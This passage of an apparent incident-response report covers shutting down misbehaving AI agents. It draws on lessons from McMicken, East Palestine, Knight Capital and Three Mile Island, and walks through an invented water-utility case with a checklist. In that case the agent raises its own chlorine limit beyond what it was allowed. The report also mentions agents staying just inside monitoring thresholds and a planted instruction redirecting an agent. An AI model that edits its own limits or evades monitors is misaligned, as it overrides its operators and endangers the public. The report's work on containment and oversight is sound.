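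More selective methods aren't ready either. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for halting dangerous AI work across many countries. All five require substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting chip manufacture. Most also rely on tools that have no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues warned that controlling a model could become impossible once copies are widely available.

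### Would anyone press the button?

A stop button only helps if someone is willing to press it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, argues that people would put off the decision for as long as possible. A shutdown immediately hurts customers, colleagues and shareholders, while its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. If it works, there may be no proof that it was needed. The essay compares this delay to that of the mayor of New Orleans, who resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived.

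The Altman case is weak evidence for this. The board did fire Altman, then lost support partly because it never gave a convincing explanation. A water manager who can point to falling tank levels would be in a stronger position. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let the test continue is better evidence, because staff saw an agent doing something suspicious and found a reason to carry on.

The essay proposes clear criteria for a shutdown, regular rehearsals and an independent person to make the decision. Its model is the range safety officer, who decides when to destroy a failing rocket. When the criteria are written and agreed in advance, staff who follow them don't have to justify the pause themselves and are less likely to be blamed for a false alarm.

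Some triggers can work without a human decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend systems that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the automatic restriction is mild, false alarms do less harm, and people can then decide whether to go further. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a security design for companies, lets some restrictions end when the user passes a check, while others stay until the security team has investigated.

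Triggers won't entirely solve the problem. The essay concedes that unambiguous criteria will be hard to write, and its author remained sceptical of shutdown as a safety plan even with all these measures. A capable agent might learn where the limits are and stay just inside them. If a faulty sensor takes the agent off the pumps three times a week, the night shift will eventually find a way to disable the trigger.

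## What do reviews of earlier unfamiliar emergencies teach?

The outside reviewers of the July 2026 intrusion did not examine how OpenAI handled it, so there is little independent evidence of how well people respond when an AI agent goes wrong. There is far more evidence on older emergencies that were just as new to the people who faced them, including investigators' detailed accounts of a battery explosion, a chemical fire after a train derailment, a runaway trading program and a nuclear accident. None of these involved an AI agent, though the trading program was similar to one.

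### The battery container at McMicken

On 19 April 2019 a smoke detector went off inside a container of lithium-ion batteries in Surprise, Arizona. The utility Arizona Public Service owned the container, known as McMicken, and used it to store solar power. Firefighters found white vapour drifting out and called for a hazardous-materials team. The main account of what followed is a federally funded study by the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI), *Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion* (2020).

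The team followed much of the usual method for an unknown chemical. It marked off a danger zone and walked around the container several times with gas meters and thermal cameras. The first readings showed dangerous levels of hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide. At about 7:50 p.m. the vapour stopped flowing, and when the team went back, the readings near the container were acceptable. The team's leaders had consulted senior fire officers and people from the companies that owned, designed and maintained the system. The team opened the door at about 8:01. About three minutes later the container exploded, seriously injuring all four members.

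According to AP's *Thermal runaway likely caused explosion at Arizona facility*, eight firefighters were injured, and a report commissioned by the utility blamed the explosion on "cascading thermal runaway", in which one overheating battery cell heats the next. Cells in thermal runaway give off flammable gas even when nothing is burning. The container's fire-suppression system could put out a flame but could not stop the cells from heating one another. The team's meters measured only the gas that had leaked out, and the team had no safe way to measure the gas still inside. The readings therefore improved while the container was still full of explosive gas.

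The team was also unlucky in its timing. NFPA Journal (2021) reported that researchers already knew such an explosion was possible but had seen few this powerful.

Staff watching an AI agent from outside could make a similar mistake. If its network traffic stops, it may have finished, but it may also be waiting for a scheduled task or working through an account nobody is watching. The comparison is imperfect because the team couldn't undo the effect of opening the door, whereas a utility can usually restore an agent's permissions an hour after removing them. Engineers can also burn more batteries to learn how they behave, while the same agent may act differently each time it runs.

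### The vent and burn at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. Five of its tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that can cause cancer. The local fire chief was the incident commander.

The railway and its contractors told him that the vinyl chloride might be polymerising, a reaction in which molecules link together and release heat. This could burst a sealed tank. They recommended a "vent and burn", in which a crew blows holes in the tanks with explosives, drains the contents and burns them. He agreed on 6 February, and the fire sent a huge black cloud over the town.

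The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the burn had been unnecessary. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) says the commander based his decision on incomplete and misleading information. OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride, had people at the scene who did not think the chemical was polymerising. They told the contractors, but the commander never heard from them. In its finding on the cause, the NTSB criticised the railway and its contractors for failing to pass on "relevant expertise and dissenting opinions", and said their inaccurate warning had "created unwarranted urgency".

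Ohio's governor, the first responders and the hazardous-materials experts have defended their decision. They said that what they knew that day made them think an explosion was probably imminent, so the burn was the best option despite the risk of toxic smoke, according to Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). The railway has also said that OxyVinyls gave inconsistent advice. The governor's defence and the NTSB's finding are compatible, because a commander can choose sensibly from the facts he has and still be wrong if somebody withheld the most important one.

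Of the four cases, this one most resembles the problem of getting facts from an AI developer. In the invented water case, a consultant to the city utility might tell the commander that the agent must go offline at once. The developer's engineer might know that the pumps would then keep following the agent's last command. The commander would need to speak to that engineer directly and ask everyone on the call whether anybody disagrees.

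The comparison has limits because OxyVinyls was advising on a well-understood chemical, whereas an AI developer may be unable to explain its own agent's behaviour. OpenAI did not recognise its agents' work until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. A developer may also have a commercial reason to keep its product running, so a commander should treat its advice as essential evidence but still check it.

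### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so it is mostly the SEC's account.

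The software split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new trading programme. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the programme started, orders reaching the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that it had finished.

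From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the company hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Knight's main monitoring tool didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

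The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. Since the trouble had begun with the new code, the team removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That left Power Peg on all eight servers, and more customer orders activated it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the company lost over $460 million. The SEC concluded that staff had needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this software.

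Of the four cases, the Knight case is the most like an AI incident. Software caused the trouble, which moved faster than the staff could diagnose it, and the best clue was in messages that nobody was reading. The failed repair also shows that going back to an earlier version, which is standard practice when new software misbehaves, can fail. At Knight, the earlier version contained the fault.

Power Peg was still much easier to deal with than an AI agent. It followed its code and would not have looked for another way to trade. It was a malfunction, so it would not have counted as a control incident under the October definition. Knight owned all eight servers and could have disconnected them without disrupting a hospital's water supply. Even so, Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders.

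### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with a fault in some water pumps. A 12-member commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported that October.

The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but it still needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water was escaping. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

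Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into a connected tank, so the tank's gauge rose while the reactor was running dry. The operators saw the rising level and decided that the system was getting too full, which their training had taught them to avoid. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

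Other instruments pointed to the open valve. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators could not silence the trivial ones. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than two hours behind. Somebody closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes.

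The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. The accident released too little radiation to have a detectable effect on physical health, but the commission estimated that it would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the plant.

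Like the light, an AI agent's log may record that the agent closed a valve when it only sent the command. To confirm that the valve closed, somebody has to look at it or measure the flow.

The emergency pumps are a harder comparison, because the automatic system was right and the people who overrode it were wrong. The case is weaker evidence against taking an agent off the pumps on suspicion than it may seem, because the emergency pumps were a simple device with one job, and their designers had built them for this kind of leak. A pump-scheduling agent makes many kinds of decision. A plant should therefore state in its written plan that staff may remove the agent on suspicion but should leave fixed protections running, such as a controller that starts a pump when a tank is low.

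### What more than one review supports

Four cases are a small sample, and all of them ended badly. Investigators seldom write long reviews of emergencies in which the crew guessed right, so these reviews can't show how often the same decisions turn out well. Investigators also know how the emergency ended, which makes the important clue more obvious to them than it was to the crew. Agreement between reviews of such different emergencies still has some value as evidence.

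Two reviews describe emergencies in which the maker's knowledge didn't reach the person in charge. At East Palestine, the maker's experts were nearby, but the commander didn't hear from them. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had studied a September 1977 incident at another plant, Davis-Besse. The same kind of valve had stuck open there and the operators had made the same mistake as later at Three Mile Island, but the plant was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still hadn't done so when Three Mile Island's operators needed them 13 months later.

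On the morning of the accident, the company had a representative on a conference call with the plant's managers. At about 6 a.m. he asked whether anyone had closed the backup valve. A staff member went to check and soon reported that it was shut. The commission could not establish whether his question had led someone to close it, but it was the right question, and an engineer from the manufacturer could have asked it two hours earlier.

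Expert advice has its own risks. The McMicken team opened the door even though representatives of the companies behind the battery were available to them. At Three Mile Island, officials at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had poor communications with the site. Some misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation, and others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. A developer's engineer advising by telephone could make the same kind of mistake, so the people at the plant have to send readings as well as ask questions.

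The case against relying on one indicator is stronger because three reviews support it. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position, the meters at McMicken took readings on the wrong side of a steel wall, and Knight's monitoring tool was inaccurate when trading was heaviest. In each case, staff got a reassuring or confusing reading of something close to what they needed to know. Responders can protect themselves by asking what each instrument measures and finding a second one that would read differently if their theory were wrong.

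Testing a fix before applying it everywhere is good practice, but only the SEC's account supports it directly. Had Knight's team removed the new code from one server and watched it for a minute, it would probably have seen the trouble spread there, and the other six good servers would have kept working properly. Disconnecting everything first would have been better still. The other cases support the broader rule of looking for evidence against a drastic step before taking it. The commander at East Palestine could not test the burn on one tank, but he could have heard from the people who thought it was unnecessary to burn any.

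The reviews also agree that staff need written criteria for the most drastic decision. The SEC wanted such criteria for disconnecting a trading system. The Los Angeles Times reported that the NTSB recommended new guidance on when responders should use a vent and burn. The Three Mile Island commission found that the procedures were so confusing that operators could read them as calling for the actions they took.

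The cases offer opposite lessons about speed. Knight's staff should have acted much sooner, while the commander at East Palestine acted under time pressure that the NTSB thought unjustified. The main difference is whether the step could be reversed. Knight could have reconnected its software later that morning, but burning the vinyl chloride could not be undone. This suggests withdrawing an AI agent's permissions quickly and taking more time over anything permanent, such as wiping a machine that holds the only logs. A town with no fallback is a difficult exception, because even a short pause there may do lasting harm.

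### Do reviews change what people do?

The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, an NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had each spotted the problem more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. None of their warnings reached the plants. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues without carrying them through to a decision. It also found that repeated studies criticising the NRC had led to very little improvement.

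Knight, too, had missed a chance to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send out bad orders. According to the SEC, Knight limited itself to changes that would "prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". OpenAI did something similar in July 2026 when it rebuilt its package server and then restarted the same tests.

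In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) did a qualitative study of the lessons in official reviews of many disasters and of how emergency services try to learn from them. They found that lessons are fairly easy to identify but much harder to learn, because they tend to stay with the people who were there and fade with time. The same failures recurred, such as uncoordinated leadership and poor communications. One review they quoted described how the incident command post had been in three separate places within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995.

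Part of the reason is that big disasters are rare. As Donahue and Tuohy point out, responders have few chances to find out whether a new strategy works. A fire department that rewrites its plan after a chemical fire may wait 20 years for the next one, and by then most of the people who wrote the plan will have retired. AI incidents may be more frequent, but the systems change much faster. A detailed lesson about one model could be out of date within months, so the lessons most worth writing down are about people, such as who is allowed to stop an agent and whom to call.

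Follow-up on reviews has remained weak. In its 2006 review of Hurricane Katrina, the White House asked the federal government to make lessons-learned and corrective-action programmes permanent, according to American City & County's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters since January 2017 and had no formal way to track whether anyone had acted on the reviews.

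In 2009 the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that many reports on past emergencies are "fantasy documents", which officials produce to show that they have done something, without investigating the event closely enough to learn from it. The people who pay for a review may also shape it. After the McMicken explosion, the utility and the battery's maker, LG Chem, both had an interest in what was found to have started the runaway. Each commissioned its own report, and the reports gave different causes.

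The evidence is better for short reviews that a team holds soon after an event. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples and found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average. Many of those teams were in training and soon repeated a similar task, unlike responders to a rare disaster. The result is also weak evidence on whether a long official report will change a fire department in another state.

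Reviews of large accidents sometimes lead to change. Within a year of Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had set up an organisation to inspect plants and share operating experience, and the NRC had begun to demand better training and control rooms. The commission that investigated the accident also proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single head, its most sweeping proposal, but this failed. After a battery explosion, Arizona Public Service postponed its plans for more batteries and took two undamaged sites offline while it looked for ways to make them safer, according to Claims Journal's *Report on Electric Storage Explosion Highlights Danger of a Growing Technology* (2020). Both accidents were expensive or alarming enough to give the companies strong reasons to act anyway, so the reviews were not the only cause of these changes.

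An outside body can also press an organisation to change. Knight's settlement with the SEC (2013) required it to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to examine areas that included its incident response. Knight then had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or propose alternatives to the SEC's staff. The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes them and keeps a public record of who has complied.

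The NTSB covers transport, so it could investigate a robotaxi crash but not the invented water shortage. The two utilities would probably have to review that themselves, and each would be tempted to blame the other or the developer. The review would be more useful if they agreed beforehand that the developer will take part and gave every recommendation an owner and a due date. They could also hold reviews before a disaster happens. If a faulty sensor keeps taking the agent off the pumps, a ten-minute debrief after each false alarm would give the night shift regular practice and a reason to get the sensor repaired.

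## What would a well-handled first day look like?

Reviews of real emergencies mostly record what people got wrong, so this section uses an invented case to put the steps in a workable order. The water utilities of Alder and Brant, two towns in the same state, use the same AI agent to set the doses of chemicals in their water. One vendor trained the model behind the agent and runs it on its own servers, so the vendor is both developer and host. Alder's engineers have told the agent to keep the chlorine in the water leaving the plant between 1.0 and 2.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L).

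The case uses real legal limits. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2009) sets the maximum for chlorine at 4.0 mg/L. The health effects it lists, such as eye and nose irritation, come from long-term exposure above that level, so one night at 5 mg/L would probably harm few people, but a dose that keeps rising is more worrying.

Staff can't simply turn off the chlorine, because it kills germs. One state rule, reproduced in Pennsylvania DEP's *SDRR by state*, requires at least 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine in the pipes. Federal rules, as reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *General requirements*, let a utility exceed 4.0 mg/L for as long as it needs to deal with contamination by microbes, for example after a main breaks. So a high dose at 2 a.m. might be the right response to a real problem.

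### Two guides written for AI incidents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an international initiative under the standards body OASIS Open. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) divides the work among an incident commander, AI engineers, legal staff and communications staff. The commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and the engineers carry out both. To contain an agent, CoSAI recommends disabling its tools, tightening its authorisation and checking that it has no more access than it needs. The framework lists "rogue agentic AI" as a kind of incident and gives a mild example, an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, so a utility whose agent acted on its own could use the framework's roles and containment steps but would have no playbook to follow.

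The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) judges readiness by how well staff can observe what an AI system is doing and how precisely they can control it. Staff who can stop a system but can't observe what it is doing tend to stop too much. The institute recommends stopping the smallest part that contains the fault and having a separate control channel, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI misbehaves. The guide is a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures to later documents.

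In the tables below, an *existing* step is already in a published plan, and an *adapted* step comes from a plan for something else. A *missing* step has no basis in the federal plans or either AI guide, so staff have to improvise it.

### The first 10 minutes (2:00 to 2:10 a.m.)

At 2:00 a.m. an alarm in Alder's control room shows 4.6 mg/L of chlorine in the outgoing water. The night operator tests a sample by hand and gets 4.8, so the instrument is working. EPA's *Guidance for Responding to Drinking Water Contamination Incidents* (2018) calls for this kind of check to rule out faulty equipment, procedural errors and normal variation. The operator also finds no report of a broken main or other contamination that would justify the dose.

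He sets the dose back to 1.5 mg/L. Five minutes later the high setting is back, and the agent's upper limit, which should be 2.5, reads 6.0. The high setting's return could have an innocent explanation, but the changed limit is more serious. At 2:10 he turns the switch on the chlorine pump from "remote" to "hand".

A card beside the switch gives the pump rate. Alder treats 4 million gallons a day and a gallon of water weighs 8.34 pounds, so a dose of 1.5 mg/L takes about 50 pounds of chlorine a day (1.5 × 4 × 8.34). The card also includes permission for the night shift to use the switch without asking anyone. The card is Alder's version of the short-term containment plan Brennen recommended.

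CoSAI advises responders to copy the evidence before containing a system. The operator is still right not to wait for a full copy, because the switch leaves the agent's logs intact and he can photograph the screen in seconds.

| Decision | Who decides | Information used | Call made | Record kept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the alarm as real | Night operator | Alarm, hand test, repair reports | None yet | Both readings, with times | Existing: EPA's contamination guidance |
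| Take the agent off the chlorine pump | Night operator | The returned setting and the changed limit | On-call superintendent | Photos of the screen, time of the switch | Adapted: general advice to plan containment in advance |

### The first hour (2:10 to 3:00 a.m.)

The superintendent takes command and has to decide how much of the agent to stop. The agent also doses fluoride and a chemical that protects the pipes from corrosion, and it writes leak reports. It has rewritten one limit and may have rewritten others, so the least she can safely stop is all of its chemical dosing. Staff switch the other pumps to manual control and block the agent's access to the dosing controllers at a firewall where it has no account. The agent keeps writing leak reports, because it only needs to read data to do so.

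She then deals with the water. The overdosing began at 1:34, so in 36 minutes the plant sent out about 100,000 gallons at roughly 4.8 mg/L. All of it went into a storage tank that already held 400,000 gallons at 1.2 mg/L. If the water mixed completely, the tank would now be at:

(100,000 × 4.8 + 400,000 × 1.2) ÷ 500,000 = 1.92 mg/L

That is well below the limit, but water in a tank may not mix evenly. She checks that another tank can supply the town until the evening, then isolates the first one and orders samples. EPA warns that such changes can disrupt service or even spread the contamination.

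EPA also suggests rating confidence in the contamination (possible, credible or confirmed) separately from its impact. Alder's case is confirmed but low in impact. EPA's example of such a case is finished water that still contains potassium permanganate, a treatment chemical. That situation requires notification but no restriction on water use.

At 2:35 the superintendent phones the vendor and asks it to preserve the agent's records. The support desk agrees, and adds that the model is running normally. In an invented case described by the Japan AI Safety Institute, a warehouse's AI agent ships goods at night after reading a planted instruction, and the investigation stalls when the developer gives the same unhelpful answer, that "the model is normal".

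The superintendent now reasons that if the model is normal, a hacker must be inside the plant's network. The theory is plausible, because in April EPA (2026) and three other agencies had warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on control equipment at water systems. At 2:50 she reports a hack to the FBI and CISA and has every password changed, both sensible steps. But she also makes the day's one serious mistake by telling staff to stop talking to the vendor, in case the intruder is using its connection. As a result, nobody asks whether other customers have the same problem.

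| Decision | Who decides | Information used | Call made | Record kept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all dosing by the agent | Superintendent, as incident commander | The changed limit, and a list of what the agent can reach | Firewall technician | Every chemical setting, before and after | Adapted: Japanese advice to stop the smallest part |
| Isolate the tank | Superintendent | Flow, readings and tank levels | Field crew | Valve times and sample results | Existing: EPA's contamination guidance |
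| Get an explanation from the vendor | Vendor's night staff | Records only the vendor holds | Vendor's support line | Name, time and exact answer | Missing: no plan sets a time limit for a useful answer |

### Hours 1 to 6 (3:00 to 8:00 a.m.)

At 3:20 the superintendent calls the state drinking water regulator, the health department and the local emergency manager. EPA's *Incident Action Checklist* (2025), written for contamination in the pipes, calls for notifying all three and warning any utility whose pipes connect with Alder's. If short-term exposure could seriously harm health, federal rules require a utility to contact the regulator within 24 hours. She tells the regulator which AI agent Alder uses and who supplies it.

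The day supervisor arrives at 6:00, reads the incident log, and fills in the box on Alder's form for evidence against the current theory. Each reset came from the agent's own account, five minutes after a correction, and the records show no unfamiliar login. An intruder could still have been steering the agent, but he can find no sign of one. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early proposal posted on an online forum, gives a good reason for such a box when it urges responders to secure the evidence before a favoured explanation becomes the official one.

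At 6:30 Brant calls the same regulator. Nobody watches Brant's plant overnight, and customers are complaining that their water smells of bleach. The regulator remembers Alder's report and connects the two utilities. A hacker in Alder's own network now looks unlikely, though one could be inside the vendor's. The superintendent phones the vendor again and asks what changed shortly before 1:34 and who else uses the agent. If she had asked at 2:50, Brant might have been dosing by hand more than three hours earlier.

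The regulator could make the connection only because both towns are in its state. In *AI-IRS*, a presentation on the Japanese guide, Nimura (2026) called for an early warning network to share such signs across organisations. The FBI, which has a duty to link related incidents, might also have made the connection, but Brant hadn't called the FBI.

The vendor has 40 customers and offers to shut the agent down for all of them at once. The superintendent objects that some plants may have nobody on site to dose by hand. So the vendor phones each utility instead, starting with those that have the highest readings, and removes the agent's access to dosing once somebody is at the pumps. If the vendor had refused to help, officials might not have been able to force it to act that morning.

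In Brant, water from a tap near a dialysis clinic measures 5.2 mg/L. Brant's manager phones the clinic and the hospital first, using the list of critical customers that EPA tells utilities to keep. The manager and the regulator then issue a "do not drink" notice for the affected streets.

| Decision | Who decides | Information used | Call made | Record kept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the authorities | Superintendent | Readings, gallons affected, tank status | Regulator, health department, emergency manager, connected utilities | Names and times | Existing: EPA's checklist |
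| Reopen the question of the cause | Superintendent, after the day supervisor's challenge | Login records, reset times, Brant's report | Vendor, then FBI and CISA | Evidence for and against each cause | Adapted: EPA's advice to re-evaluate as facts arrive |
| Restrict drinking in Brant | Brant's manager, with the regulator | Tap tests and complaints | Critical customers, then the public | Text and time of each notice | Existing: EPA's checklist |
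| Remove the agent at other utilities | Vendor | Readings, and whether staff are at the pumps | All 40 customers | A list of sites, with times | Missing: no plan sets the order or says who coordinates |

### Hours 6 to 24 (8:00 a.m. to 2:00 a.m.)

By 11:00 the vendor has read the agent's records and found that the agent received an update at 1:30 a.m. with instructions to keep more chlorine at the far ends of each network. The agent met that target by raising its own upper limit, which nobody had told it to do. The vendor finds no planted instruction and no unfamiliar login on its side, so Alder provisionally classes the event as a control incident and tells the FBI and CISA. The vendor saves the model's raw outputs, as CoSAI recommends.

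It also checks the limits at all the other customers. At three of them, the agent has raised the limit, but the dose is still normal. A search for high chlorine alone would have missed these three.

Alder and the vendor then disagree about who was responsible for the limit. Alder chose the number, the vendor stored it where the agent could edit it, and neither had checked. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* describes a second framework that assigns exactly one responsible party to each component of an AI system. The framework would have helped when they wrote their contract. They can settle the disagreement after the water is safe.

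Guidance on public statements also conflicts. CoSAI makes legal staff accountable for outside communications, while under the Incident Command System the commander approves them. Alder follows the Incident Command System here because people may need a warning about their water before a lawyer is available.

Samples from the top, middle and bottom of the isolated tank measure between 1.8 and 2.1 mg/L, and at 3:00 p.m. the regulator agrees that Alder can reopen it. Brant flushes its pipes and lifts the notice street by street. The agent stays off dosing overnight in both towns, so enough people have to be found for a second night of hand tests.

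| Decision | Who decides | Information used | Call made | Record kept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the tank | Superintendent, with the regulator | Samples from three depths | Regulator | Results and approval | Existing: EPA's clearance steps |
| Keep the agent off dosing | Alder's general manager | The vendor's findings and the checks still to do | Vendor | Reasons, and what would change the decision | Adapted: CoSAI's approval by leadership |
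| Staff the second night | Superintendent | Hours each person has worked | Neighbouring utilities | Roster and hourly hand tests | Adapted: mutual aid exists, but no plan sets a minimum crew |

### Conditions for restart

Safe water doesn't mean that the agent is ready to return. EPA covers clearing the pipes and CoSAI covers restoring an AI system, so Alder has to combine them. It sets these conditions:

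- *A tested cause.* The vendor reproduces the failure on a copy of the controls, using that night's data, and shows that the repaired agent doesn't repeat it over many runs. Nimura proposed recreating real incidents in a similar way, to test how ready an organisation is to respond.
- *A limit the agent can't edit.* The 2.5 mg/L cap moves into the dosing controller, where the agent has no permission to change it.
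- *A practised stop.* Every shift has used the hand switch and the firewall block in a drill.
- *Clean settings.* Staff have compared every limit and dose with a copy from before the update.
- *A gradual return.* The agent only recommends doses for two weeks, then controls chlorine by day, and later at night. CoSAI also recommends a phased return, with extra monitoring.
- *The utility's approval.* Alder's general manager, not the vendor, approves each stage after consulting the regulator.

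If the vendor can't establish the cause, Alder can still use the agent's recommendations but shouldn't give it back control of the pumps.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also envisions an AI "incident judge" that would work out the cause of a fault and contain it automatically. Such a system might have stopped the agent in Brant while nobody was watching. A fixed cap in the controller would also have stopped it, at much lower cost and without relying on another AI.

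### One-page checklist

#### First 10 minutes

- Confirm the reading with a hand test.
- Look for a genuine reason for the dose, such as a broken main.
- Correct the setting once and see whether it stays corrected.
- If it changes back, switch the pump to hand at the rate on the card. Don't turn the chlorine off.
- Photograph the screen, write down the time and call the superintendent.

#### First hour

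- Name one incident commander.
- Take the agent off every chemical it doses, and block its access from a system it can't change.
- Work out how much water is affected and where it is.
- Ask the vendor what the agent did, what changed, who else uses it and who can stop it.
- Ask the vendor to keep all records and to warn its other customers, whatever the cause.

#### Hours 1 to 6

- Call the regulator, the health department, the emergency manager and connected utilities. Name the AI agent and the vendor.
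- Report a possible intrusion to the FBI and CISA, and keep the other explanations open.
- Have someone new to the incident look for evidence against the current theory.
- Phone hospitals and dialysis clinics before issuing a public notice.
- Agree with the vendor on the order in which other sites will switch to hand dosing.

#### Hours 6 to 24

- Test the water and get the regulator's approval before returning it to service.
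- Check every limit the agent could have changed, even where the dose looks normal.
- Find a rested crew for the second night.
- Leave the agent off dosing until it meets the written restart conditions.
- Set a date for the review and invite the vendor.
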